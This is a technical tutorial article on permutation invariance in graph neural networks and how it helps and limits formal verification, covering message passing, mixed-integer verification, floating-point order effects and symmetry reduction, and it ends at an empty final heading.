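# Permutation invariance in graph neural networks: what it gives verification and what it rules out

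## Graph neural networks and what verifying one means

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes and edges that join some pairs of nodes, and each node has a vector of numbers called its features. As with other neural networks, training adjusts the network's many numerical weights so that its outputs fit a set of examples. A lot of data can be represented as graphs, including molecules (atoms joined by bonds) and power grids (substations joined by transmission lines). *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) reviews twelve areas of use, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) mentions travel times in Google Maps and the search for new antibiotics.

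A graph's nodes must be numbered before a computer can store it, but the numbering is arbitrary. A graph neural network is permutation invariant if its output for a graph stays the same however the nodes are renumbered. Formally verifying a trained network means trying to prove that its outputs meet some condition on every input in a given set. Permutation invariance affects verification in two ways: a proof about one numbering may apply to all the others, and an invariant network cannot satisfy a condition that requires different outputs for two numberings of the same graph.

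### A graph and its numberings

The path 1-2-3 is a graph with three nodes, where one edge joins nodes 1 and 2 and another joins nodes 2 and 3. In this example, the nodes have the features 1, 2 and 4, respectively. Two matrices represent the graph and its features. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row u and column v if an edge joins nodes u and v, and a 0 otherwise, so its rows here are (0 1 0), (1 0 1) and (0 1 0). The feature matrix X has one row per node. Each node here has one feature, so X is a single column with entries 1, 2 and 4.

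Nodes have no natural order, so writing these matrices down requires choosing one, and Veličković points out that this order is arbitrary. If we instead number the middle node 1 and the left-hand node 2, the rows of A become (0 1 1), (1 0 0) and (1 0 0), and X becomes 2, 1, 4. Both matrices have changed, but the graph is still a node with feature 2 between nodes with features 1 and 4.

The second pair of matrices is a *relabelling* of the first. A renumbering corresponds to a permutation matrix P, which has exactly one 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Relabelling turns A into PAP^T and X into PX, where P^T is P with its rows and columns exchanged. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if one is a relabelling of the other. The *orbit* of a graph is the set of all its relabellings.

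Three nodes can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways, and ten nodes in 3,628,800. For the path with features 1, 2, 4, the six numberings give six different pairs of matrices, so the orbit has six members. If the last feature is 1 instead of 4, swapping the numbers of the two end nodes gives back the same A and the same X. A relabelling that leaves a graph and its features unchanged is an *automorphism*. The path with features 1, 2, 1 has two automorphisms, the swap and the trivial one that moves nothing, so its orbit has three members, one for each number the middle node can have. In general, the size of the orbit is n! divided by the number of automorphisms. Without features, the swap is always an automorphism of the path, but giving the ends different features, such as 1 and 4, rules it out.

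### Message passing

Most GNNs consist of message-passing layers. In each layer every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them into one vector by an operation that ignores their order, and computes its own new vector from that summary and its old vector. Common choices for the summary are the sum, the mean and the maximum. In the form that Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, use, the new vector of node v is

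ReLU(W₁ · (old vector of v) + W₂ · (summary of the neighbours' old vectors) + b),

where training fixes the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b, and ReLU replaces each negative number by 0 and leaves the rest alone. All nodes share the same weights. One trained network can therefore process graphs of any size, which an ordinary network with one input slot per node could not do.

The smallest useful example has one number per node, W₁ and W₂ equal to 1, b equal to 0, and the sum as its summary. Each node's new value is then ReLU(own value + sum of neighbours' values). On the path 1-2-3 with features 1, 2, 4:

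- node 1 has node 2 as its neighbour and gets 1 + 2 = 3;
- node 2 has both ends as neighbours and gets 2 + 1 + 4 = 7;
- node 3 has node 2 as its neighbour and gets 4 + 2 = 6.

ReLU changes nothing here because every total is positive. If node 1 had a feature of −3, its total would be −1 and ReLU would set it to 0. A second layer of the same kind would turn 3, 7, 6 into 10, 16, 13, and only then would node 3's feature affect node 1. After k layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes up to k edges away.

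To get a single output for the graph, the network adds up the new values: 3 + 7 + 6 = 16. A real network usually processes the sum further. In Schwarzentruber's *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, the network multiplies the sum by learned weights, adds a constant and answers "yes" if the result is at least zero.

One answer per graph suits questions such as whether a molecule is toxic. Other tasks need an answer for each node, such as predicting what each protein does in a network of interacting proteins. For these, the network skips the final sum and applies a classifier to each node's vector. Still other tasks concern a pair of nodes, such as whether a drug might treat a disease. Veličković describes a classifier for these that takes the two nodes' vectors side by side, which for the two ends of the path would be 3 and 6. Renumbering the nodes should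 leave a graph's output unchanged (invariance), and each node's output should move with the node (equivariance). *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) explains that the predicted property of a molecule should not depend on how someone indexed its atoms.

### Proof over a set of inputs

Verifying a network means proving a statement about all the inputs in a set, whereas testing it means running it on some of them. Suppose the feature of node 1 in the toy example can take any value x from 0 to 2. The three new values are x + 2, x + 6 and 6, and the output is 2x + 14, which lies between 14 and 18. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of test runs can do. Even a clever search for bad inputs does not replace a proof, because, as Liu and colleagues stress, failing to find an attack does not imply that none exists.

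A *property* consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that their outputs must meet. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call these the pre-condition and the post-condition. A tool in that competition can prove the property, find a counterexample (an allowed input whose output breaks the condition), or leave the property undecided. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided result earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The listed benchmarks include no GNNs, so the evidence on verifying GNNs comes from separate, smaller studies.

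Two kinds of question dominate those studies. *Robustness* asks whether every allowed change to a given input keeps the answer as it was. For graphs one has to say what an allowed change is, and Liu and colleagues do it with a range for each feature, a list of node pairs whose edge an attacker may add or delete, a limit on the total number of edge changes, and a further limit for each node. In the toy example, fix the features at 1, 2, 4 and allow at most one edge change anywhere. This leaves four graphs:

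| Change to the path 1-2-3 | New values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 7, 6 | 16 |
| delete edge 1-2 | 1, 6, 6 | 13 |
| delete edge 2-3 | 3, 3, 4 | 10 |
| add edge 1-3 | 7, 7, 7 | 21 |

If the network outputs "yes" for values of 15 or more, it is not robust on this graph, because deleting either edge changes the output to "no". With a threshold of 10, it is robust. Four runs are enough to prove either result because there are only four cases. A graph with 20 nodes and up to five edge changes has about two billion cases, and when features can vary over a range of real numbers, the cases can't all be checked one by one.

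A GNN can fail to be robust to changes in even a mundane feature. A dataset of Amazon users, used to test fraud detection, includes username length as a feature. Liu and colleagues let that feature vary between 1 and 10 and held everything else fixed. For 29.1% of the nodes they checked, they found a change that altered the prediction of a GNN that averages over neighbours.

A *reachability* property holds if at least one allowed input gives an output that meets a given condition. In the table, an output above 20 is reachable, by adding an edge, and an output of exactly 12 is not. A robustness property holds if every allowed input gives an output that meets the condition. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) makes explicit that the two questions are complements. For example, "every output is at least 15" is true exactly when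 "some output is below 15" is false, so an algorithm that decides either kind of property also decides the other if we negate the output condition and swap yes and no.

"Reachability" also has a related meaning. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) use "reachability analysis" to mean computing the whole set of possible outputs, which is {10, 13, 16, 21} in the toy example. That set is enough to answer any reachability question about these inputs. Their tool applies the idea to GNNs that model power grids, with ranges for the node and edge features, though for many networks it computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one.

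Whether such a shortcut is acceptable depends on two properties of a verifier, for which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true statement. For example, a verifier that ignores the limit of one edge change and allows for every node losing all its neighbours can prove that the output is at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. This bound is correct, and so is anything proved from it, so the verifier is sound. But it is incomplete, because it cannot prove that the output is at least 10, which is also true, and instead ends in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state.

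Some tools are unsound. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the input set, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a property as proven if the resulting range of outputs contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and the tool's developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Sound tools also come with a caveat, because many of the algorithms assume exact real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues note, while the network runs on a machine that rounds.

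### Searching with a mixed-integer program

An exact (sound and complete) verifier must check a huge set of graphs without listing them. The usual tool is a *mixed-integer program*, which is the problem of minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers.

The toy example fits this form. The variable e₁₂ is 1 if an edge joins nodes 1 and 2 and 0 otherwise, and e₁₃ and e₂₃ are defined the same way. An edge adds each endpoint's feature to the other endpoint's value, so the output is 7 + 3e₁₂ + 5e₁₃ + 6e₂₃. Allowing at most one edge change to the path gives the constraint (1 − e₁₂) + e₁₃ + (1 − e₂₃) ≤ 1. The question is then whether the output can lie between 11 and 12.

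The solver first lets the variables take any value from 0 to 1, not just whole numbers. This *relaxation* is easy to solve, and one solution is e₁₂ = 1, e₁₃ = 0, e₂₃ = 1/3, which gives an output of 12. A graph can't contain a third of an edge, so the solver *branches* on e₂₃, creating two subproblems. Setting e₂₃ = 0 uses up the one permitted change, so e₁₂ = 1, e₁₃ = 0 and the output is 10. Setting e₂₃ = 1 gives an output of at least 13. Neither subproblem has a solution, even in relaxed form, so the solver has proved that no allowed graph gives an output between 11 and 12 without checking all four graphs.

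Larger problems repeat these steps, and the branches form a tree. When the task is to minimise something, the solver also keeps the best whole-number solution found so far and discards, or *prunes*, any branch whose relaxation has no better solution. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes this procedure in full. In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat robustness as a minimisation problem of this kind. They minimise the margin, which is the network's score for its original answer minus its score for a rival answer. If the smallest margin over all allowed graphs is positive for every rival, the network is robust. A graph with a negative margin is a counterexample.

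A trained network needs more variables than the toy example. Each ReLU gets its own 0/1 variable for "on" or "off". After the first layer, the values that travel along the edges are also unknown, so the program contains nonlinear products of an edge variable and a node's value. Hojny and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and four inequalities that force the variable to equal the node's value if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. These inequalities use a lower and an upper bound on the node's value. Loose bounds make the relaxation loose, which tends to increase branching.

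The number of edge variables grows with the square of the number of nodes, and each variable is indexed by two node numbers. The solver treats e₁₂ = 1 and e₁₃ = 1 as different choices, even when they describe the same graph with its nodes numbered differently.

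## Why reordering nodes should not change the output, and when it does

### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be a function that takes an adjacency matrix A and a feature matrix X. If f returns one output for the whole graph, it is *permutation invariant* when

f(PAP^T, PX) = f(A, X)

for every graph and every permutation matrix P. If f returns one row of output per node, it is *permutation equivariant* when

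f(PAP^T, PX) = P f(A, X).

The second equation means that each node keeps its output and only the output's row changes. *What Functions Can Graph Neural Networks Generate?* (Fereydounian, Hassani and Karbasi, 2022) calls this property permutation compatibility and writes it node by node. The node numbered i after relabelling must get the output it had under its old number. Some papers, such as *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019), put the transpose on the other side and relabel A as P^TAP, which applies the reverse renumbering. The reverse of a renumbering is also a renumbering, so the condition over all P is the same.

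Message-passing layers satisfy the second equation whatever their trained weights are. Each layer computes a node's new vector from its old vector and a summary of its neighbours' old vectors. Renumbering the nodes changes only the order in which a computer lists these vectors. The sum, mean and maximum are the same in any order, so the node gets the same new vector. By induction, this holds for any number of layers, because the input features move with their nodes and each layer preserves that property.

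For the sum, the same proof takes a few lines of matrix algebra. Put the nodes' old vectors in the rows of a matrix H. A layer then computes ReLU(HU + AHV + B), where U and V are the transposes of the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and every row of B is the vector b. Relabelling replaces A by PAP^T and H by PH:

- The first term becomes PHU.
- The neighbour term becomes PAP^TPHV, which equals P(AHV) because P^TP is the identity matrix.
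- B stays as it is, and since its rows are all identical, B = PB.

The total inside the ReLU is therefore P times the old total. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the layer's output is also P times its old output. Gama and colleagues show the same equation for graph filters, which apply a weighted sum of powers of A to the features. They stress that it holds even though P is not an input to the filter.

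A graph-level network combines its final node vectors by taking their sum, average or maximum. This step ignores the order of the nodes, so it turns an equivariant network into an invariant one. Any later layers work on a single vector that does not depend on how the nodes were numbered.

The toy network shows both equations at work. Take the path with features 1, 2, 4 and number the middle node 1 and the left-hand node 2, so that X becomes 2, 1, 4:

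- node 1 has both ends as neighbours and gets 2 + 1 + 4 = 7;
- node 2 has node 1 as its neighbour and gets 1 + 2 = 3;
- node 3 has node 1 as its neighbour and gets 4 + 2 = 6.

The values were 3, 7, 6 under the original numbering. The first two have swapped, just as the nodes did, and the sum is still 16. A second layer gives 16, 10, 13 instead of 10, 16, 13.

A plain neural network that takes the adjacency matrix as one long list of numbers has no such guarantee, because each position in the list has its own weight. Suppose its output is e₁₂ + 2e₁₃ + 3e₂₃, with the same 0/1 edge variables as in the mixed-integer program. The original path has edges 1-2 and 2-3, which gives 4. The renumbered path has edges 1-2 and 1-3, which gives 3. A linear function like this is invariant only if all three weights are equal, and then it can only count edges. Deeper plain networks can compute more complex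 invariant functions, but their design doesn't force them to be invariant. Training on many numberings of each graph brings them closer to invariance but doesn't make them exactly invariant.

### Invariant tasks and invariant models

A task's invariance is separate from a model's invariance. Predicting a molecule's toxicity is an invariant task, but a plain network trained on it may still classify the same molecule as toxic under one numbering of its atoms and harmless under another, so at least one of its answers is wrong.

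The opposite mismatch occurs when the order carries information. Take the sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", make each word a node, join adjacent words by an undirected edge, and number the words by position. The two graphs are relabellings of each other, since both are a path with "bites" between "dog" and "man". An invariant network must therefore give both sentences the same answer, even if the task is to say who was bitten. Directed edges from each word to the next would solve the problem by encoding the order in the graph itself.

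Fereydounian and colleagues sort several familiar graph functions by whether they are compatible with renumbering the nodes. A node's degree (its number of edges, or their total weight) is compatible. So are the size of the largest clique (the largest set of nodes that are all joined to each other) and the minimum cut (the smallest total edge weight whose removal splits the graph in two). The distance from each node to node 1 is not compatible. On the path 1-2-3, the left-hand end is node 1 and has distance 0, but if we give the number 1 to the middle node, that end has distance 1. A function that applies different formulas to nodes 2 and 3 is also incompatible, because its output depends on how the nodes are numbered.

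### Establishing that a model is invariant

If you have access to the architecture, you can prove equivariance once for all possible network weights, as above. Fereydounian and colleagues do this for a very general class of GNN. In each round, a node sums φ(own vector, other node's vector, weight of the edge between them) over all other nodes, where φ can be any function. They also show that two such rounds can reproduce any other order-free way of combining the neighbours, so the result covers means and maxima too.

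Without such a proof, one has to check the function itself. The definition sets one condition for each of the n! permutations and each of the n node outputs, which makes n · n! conditions, or 36,288,000 for ten nodes. Fereydounian and colleagues reduce this to n(n−1)/2 conditions, or 45 for ten nodes, all on the output at one fixed node number, say 1. Swapping the numbers of any two other nodes must leave the output at number 1 unchanged, which accounts for (n−1)(n−2)/2 conditions. For each other number j, swapping 1 and j must give number 1 the output that number j had before, which accounts for the remaining n−1. These conditions are enough because any renumbering can be done as a series of swaps.

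Each of the 45 conditions must hold on every graph. Suppose a renumbering consists of two swaps, the first taking graph G to G′ and the second taking G′ to G″. To conclude that f(G) = f(G″), we need the first swap to leave the output unchanged on G and the second to leave it unchanged on G′. Testing both swaps on G does not establish the second condition.

Passing every swap test at one numbering does not prove that a function is invariant. For example, the path with features 1, 2, 4 has six numberings. One swap from the original reaches three of the others, and the remaining two are two swaps away. A function that returns 17 on one of those two and 16 on the other five numberings passes all three swap tests at the original, even though its output depends on the numbering.

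Tests on randomly chosen graphs can miss a violation of permutation invariance. Adding ReLU(x₁ − 1000) to the output of an invariant network, where x₁ is the feature of node 1, breaks its invariance. If all the test graphs have features below 1000, the extra term is zero and every test passes. But if node 1 has a feature of 2000, the term adds 1000 to the output, and swapping its number with that of a node whose feature is below 1000 removes the term. A verifier can instead put two copies of a plain ReLU network into one mixed-integer program, swap two node numbers in the second copy's input, and check whether the outputs can differ anywhere in a bounded range of features. Ten nodes require 45 queries, one for each pair, and each query covers infinitely many graphs.

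### Designs that depend on the order

Several common design choices break the proof from the architecture, usually at one identifiable step.

A graph neural network's output can depend on node order if it summarises each node's neighbours with a recurrent network, which reads a list item by item and updates an internal state each time. Suppose the state starts at 0 and the recurrent network halves it before adding each new value. In a three-node path, the middle node has neighbours with values 1 and 4. Reading 1 first gives 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, and reading 4 first gives 2 + 1 = 3. If the software lists neighbours by node number, swapping the two end nodes' numbers changes the middle node's output. Shuffling the list during training makes the network less sensitive to the order but not invariant. Averaging over all orders restores exact invariance (both numberings then give 3.75), but a node with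 ten neighbours has 3,628,800 orders.

Positional encodings are extra features that describe where in the graph a node lies. They often come from eigenvectors of a matrix built from A, and an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. For the path, one eigenvector of the Laplacian (the diagonal matrix of node degrees minus A) assigns 1, 0 and −1 to the left, middle and right nodes, but −1, 0 and 1 are just as valid. If a program chooses the sign by making the first nonzero entry positive, whichever end has the lower number gets 1. Adding the encoding to the features 1, 2, 4 then gives 2, 2, 3 if that is the left end, or 0, 2, 5 if it is the right. After one toy layer, the left end has the value 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

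The layers are still equivariant in this case. The fault is in the step that prepares their input, so a proof that starts from the finished features will not reveal it. Other designs deliberately add node identifiers or random numbers so that the network can distinguish nodes it would otherwise treat alike.

Ties can also make the output depend on how the nodes are numbered. Suppose that after one toy layer the network keeps only the node with the highest value and outputs that node's original feature. On a path with features 1, 2, 0, the layer gives 3, 3, 2, so the left-hand and middle nodes tie. Most software would return the tied node with the lower number, so the output is 1 if that is the left-hand node and 2 if it is the middle node. Random tests with real-valued features would almost never produce an exact tie, but features that are counts or categories often do.

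### Addition on a real computer

Even a plain sum can depend on the order, because computers do not add real numbers exactly. They store a number in *floating point*, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Near 10^8 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. As a result,

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1.

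Suppose a node has three neighbours with the values 10^8, 1 and −10^8, and the software adds them in order of node number. Of the six possible orders, the two that add the 1 last give 1, and the other four give 0. A classifier that outputs "yes" for sums of 0.5 or more could therefore change its output when someone renumbers the graph. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, give a similar example with 1, −1 and 0.01 in a format with two decimal digits. They conclude that a GNN that adds in node order could give different results for two nodes that are identical up to renumbering.

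Rounding doesn't affect the toy network because it adds only whole numbers, and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adds those exactly as long as every total stays below 2^24. Trained networks have fractional weights, so rounding affects almost every sum they compute, and reordering the nodes can change the output.

In practice, the order of addition can vary even when the node numbering does not. The widely used library PyTorch Geometric often combines neighbours with operations that run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, report severe variation between runs for operations of this type. A deterministic setting makes repeated runs agree but does not make the network invariant. If the program always adds neighbours in the order in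 which they are stored, renumbering the nodes can still change that order.

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested how often the order of addition changes a GNN's answer. They trained 100 copies of a ten-layer GNN on Cora, a standard dataset of research papers linked by citations, and ran each copy 10,000 times on 500 nodes. They also used gradient descent to search for the worst possible order, and ran a separate large matrix multiplication on the same GPU to disturb the order. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500.

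| Change to the input features | Deterministic run | Worst order found | Disturbed by another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 405 | 402 | 403 |
| random noise, size 0.001 | 405 | 405 | 405 |
| targeted attack, size 0.01 | 316 | 298 | 303 |

The targeted attack moves inputs towards the decision boundary, where two classes score equally and rounding can change the predicted class. The averages have standard deviations of roughly 8 to 21 across the 100 models, so a gap of two or three answers between columns is weak evidence by itself. The flips on individual nodes are better evidence, since only the order of addition changed. The worst-order search assumes that the hardware could produce any order, which may be too pessimistic. The outside disturbance, by contrast, was a real program on a real GPU, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues counted it as a success only if it caused the error in at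 least 75% of 1,000 runs.

Reordering does not change the classification of inputs well away from the boundary. In a simpler test, Shanmugavelu and colleagues reordered a sum of 1,000 products whose exact value was 0. With 64-bit numbers, this changed the result by up to about 3 × 10^−9. Once they shifted the input 2.4 × 10^−9 past the boundary, none of the orders they tried changed the classification.

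### Sums that ignore the order by definition

Logicians who study GNNs over floating-point numbers need the networks to be invariant, so they define the sum in a way that doesn't depend on node order. Ahvonen and colleagues sort the values into increasing order before adding them. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) and *Graph neural networks and MSO* (2025) later adopt the same rule. *On the Computational Capability of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) instead rounds only once, after the whole summation. Both rules give the same result for every node numbering, but the two results can differ. For the values −10^8, 1 and 10^8, sorting and adding in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0, while rounding once at the end gives 1.

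Sorting also limits how far a network can count. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that every floating-point format has some number k such that copies of a value beyond the k-th do not change the sorted sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a running total of ones stops growing at 2^24 = 16,777,216, because adding another 1 rounds back down. A sum over real numbers has no such limit, so a network that sorts before adding floating-point numbers is slightly different from, and weaker than, one that sums real numbers.

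*Quantized* GNNs store numbers in a small fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, define aggregation as a function of a multiset, a collection in which repetitions count but order does not, so by definition reordering the neighbours cannot change the result. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, give a procedure that groups the neighbours by value, multiplies each value by the number of neighbours that have it, and adds the products in a fixed order. This assumes that adding a value k times is the same as multiplying it by k. They note in a footnote that this is true for some fixed-point formats (those with a set number of decimal places) but not for floating point. In 64-bit floating point, adding ten copies of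 0.1 one after another gives 0.9999999999999999, while 10 × 0.1 gives exactly 1.

The order of addition matters even for whole numbers if totals *saturate*, meaning they stop at the largest value the format can hold. If that value is 3, then (3 + 1) − 1 = 2 but 3 + (1 − 1) = 3.

All these definitions are consistent, and theorems about them are about invariant networks. The theorems apply to a deployed GNN only if its software adds in the same way. Sälzer and colleagues note that PyTorch Geometric uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and that its parallel operations do not sort the neighbours' values before adding them.

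### Proofs that fail for the deployed network

Because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. Many verifiers account for rounding, but only in their own calculations. They commonly use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, then rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

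For the earlier sum of 10^8, 1 and −10^8, adding in that order with 32-bit interval arithmetic gives [10^8, 10^8 + 8] and then [0, 8], which contains both possible outputs, 0 and 1. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, it gets [1, 1]. This correctly bounds the exact sum, but a deployed program that adds in a different order will output 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves more generally that interval bounds are safe if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier follows it, but that if any order is possible, there are inputs for which the bounds from some order miss a possible output.

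Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity used the order dependence of floating-point addition to build an attack. They hid a neuron in an image classifier that adds 512 small numbers totalling 2, then a very large number, then its negative. Adding from left to right gives 2. If the large number comes early, rounding discards the small ones and the result can be 0, which makes the classifier give wrong answers. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in seven of the eight tested combinations of software, hardware and batch size, and 0.11% in the eighth. Six of the ten verifier configurations missed the problem, and the researchers attributed the other four detections to luck. All ten missed a harder variant, although its bad behaviour appeared in none of the eight settings.

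These results come from image classifiers built to deceive, so they do not show how often an ordinary GNN would fail. However, a GNN is easier to attack in this way if its software sums over neighbours in node order, because the attacker can set the order by renumbering the input and needs no control over the hardware.

A verifier can guard against this by allowing for every order at once. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum of n products. Leaving aside a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero, the error is at most

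((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds in whatever order the computer adds. For 10^8, 1 and −10^8 it comes to about 36, so nobody can be sure that the computed sum even has the right sign. For 1, 2 and 4 it is about 0.000001. Murray's certifier accumulates such bounds through the layers and subtracts them from the margin before it declares an input robust.

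The correction makes little difference for most ordinary networks. Murray tested an exact-arithmetic verifier on three normally trained image classifiers, using ordinary test images and the usual perturbation size, and found no errors in its certificates. He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, however, he found a permitted perturbation that changed the 32-bit network's classification. Murray's method covers only dense networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The bound on a single sum also applies to GNNs, because summing the neighbours' values is the same as taking the dot product of all the nodes' values with a row of zeros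 and ones in A.

Requiring a larger margin can repair a proof that assumes exact invariance. Let f be the exact network and g the deployed program, and suppose their outputs differ by at most E on every allowed graph, for any order of addition. If G′ is a relabelling of G, then f(G′) = f(G), so g(G′) and g(G) differ by at most 2E. A proof that the exact margin exceeds E for one numbering therefore covers the deployed program for all numberings. If the verifier analysed the deployed program in one fixed order, the margin must exceed 2E. A proof that the exact margin is merely positive, or at least zero, does not cover the deployed program. This matters most for a verifier that uses invariance to skip numberings, because it never checks the ones it skips.

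The toy network came close to this problem. It was robust with a threshold of 10, but deleting edge 2-3 gave an output of exactly 10, leaving no margin. The proof holds for the program only because small whole numbers add without rounding error. With features of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and a threshold of 1, the exact network would still be robust, but rounding could change the program's answer after that deletion.

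## When one graph can stand for all its relabellings

An invariant network gives every numbering of a graph the same output, so a verifier that has checked one numbering can skip the rest. Let G stand for a graph together with its features, and PG for its relabelling by P. Let S be the set of allowed inputs and R the set of graphs that the verifier searches. The reduction is as follows:

*If f is invariant and every graph in S has at least one relabelling in R, then any condition that f's outputs meet on all of R, they also meet on all of S.*

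To prove this, take any G in S. Some relabelling PG is in R, so f(PG) meets the condition. Since f(G) = f(PG) by invariance, f(G) meets it too.

This keeps the verifier sound. To keep it complete too, R must contain only relabellings of graphs in S. Any H in R that breaks the condition is then a relabelling PG of some G in S, and G breaks it too. Without this requirement, the verifier could report a counterexample that is not an allowed input under any numbering.

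There are eight graphs on three nodes. If every feature is 1, each node in the toy network gets 1 plus its number of neighbours, so the output is 3 plus twice the number of edges. The eight graphs fall into four orbits, one for each number of edges from 0 to 3, and the outputs are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Four runs, one per orbit, are therefore enough to prove that the output does not exceed 9 on any of the eight graphs.

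A proof for S also holds for every relabelling of S, because S can serve as R for the larger set that contains all those relabellings. For the path 1-2-3 with features x, 2, 4 and x between 0 and 2, the output lay between 14 and 18. The same bounds hold for the other five numberings, as long as the range moves with its node. If the left-hand end becomes node 2, then node 2's feature varies from 0 to 2.

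### How many cases the reduction removes

A graph on n nodes has n(n−1)/2 pairs of nodes, and each pair either has an edge or does not, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) labelled graphs (graphs with numbered nodes). The table's counts up to relabelling come from *Number of simple graphs on n unlabeled nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Nodes | Labelled graphs | Up to relabelling | Reduction factor | n! |
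|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 11 | 5.8 | 24 |
| 6 | 32,768 | 156 | 210 | 720 |
| 8 | 268,435,456 | 12,346 | 21,743 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 2^45 ≈ 3.5 × 10^13 | 12,005,168 | 2,930,769 | 3,628,800 |

The factor is at most n! because no orbit has more than n! members. It is smaller when some graphs have automorphisms other than the identity, because their orbits are smaller. The factor equals n! divided by the average number of automorphisms of a labelled graph. If each graph in an orbit has k automorphisms, the orbit contains n!/k graphs, so the automorphisms in each orbit add up to n!. The total is therefore n! times the number of orbits, and dividing it by the number of labelled graphs gives the average. On three nodes, the empty graph and the triangle have six automorphisms each and the other six graphs have two each. The average is 24/8 = 3, and the factor is 6/3 = 2.

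Larger graphs rarely have automorphisms other than the identity. Swapping two nodes leaves a graph unchanged only if each of the other n−2 nodes is a neighbour of both or of neither, which is true of 1/2^(n−2) of labelled graphs. There are n(n−1)/2 swaps, so the average number of automorphisms is roughly 1 + n(n−1)/2^(n−1). OEIS lists the same correction in its formula for the number of graphs. At 15 nodes the average is about 1.013, so the reduction factor is 98.7% of 15!.

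Features also remove automorphisms. If each node of a three-node graph has a feature that is either 0 or 1, there are 64 labelled inputs and 20 up to relabelling, so the reduction factor rises from 2 to 3.2. For continuous features, the reduction is in the volume of inputs. If each of the three nodes has a feature that can take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the graph, requiring x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ leaves a sixth of the cube of possible feature values.

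Restricting S can lower the factor, because the remaining graphs may be unusually symmetric. Itzhakov and Codish (2015), in *Breaking Symmetries in Graph Search with Canonizing Sets*, searched for eight-node graphs in which no three nodes are all neighbours of each other and no four are all non-neighbours. They found 17,640 labelled graphs but only three up to relabelling. That is an average of 5,880 labelled graphs for each of the three, well below 8! = 40,320.

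The factor can also be 1. The earlier robustness example fixed the features of nodes 1, 2 and 3 at 1, 2 and 4, and the verifier had to check four graphs. None of the four is a relabelling of another, so the verifier can't skip any. Even when S contains every numbering, the number of remaining cases grows quickly with the number of nodes, and 12 nodes still leave about 165 billion graphs.

### Models and conditions that depend on the numbering

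The reduction fails if the model is not invariant. The plain network with output e₁₂ + 2e₁₃ + 3e₂₃ gives 4 on the path 1-2-3. A verifier that checked only this numbering could wrongly conclude that the output is at most 4 on every three-node path, when the path with node 3 in the middle gives 5. Rounding can cause a smaller error of the same kind in a network that is invariant in exact arithmetic, so the proof then needs a margin for rounding error.

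The condition can depend on the numbering even if the network's output does not. On the path with features 1, 2, 4, the toy network outputs 16 under every numbering. The condition "the output is at most five times node 1's feature" holds if node 1 is the end with feature 4, because the limit is then 20. It fails if node 1 is the end with feature 1, because the limit is then 5.

A condition that mentions the input must therefore hold for the relabelled graph PG and its output exactly when it holds for G and its output. "At most five times the largest feature" meets this requirement, as does any condition on a graph-level output alone.

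### A proof that checks nothing

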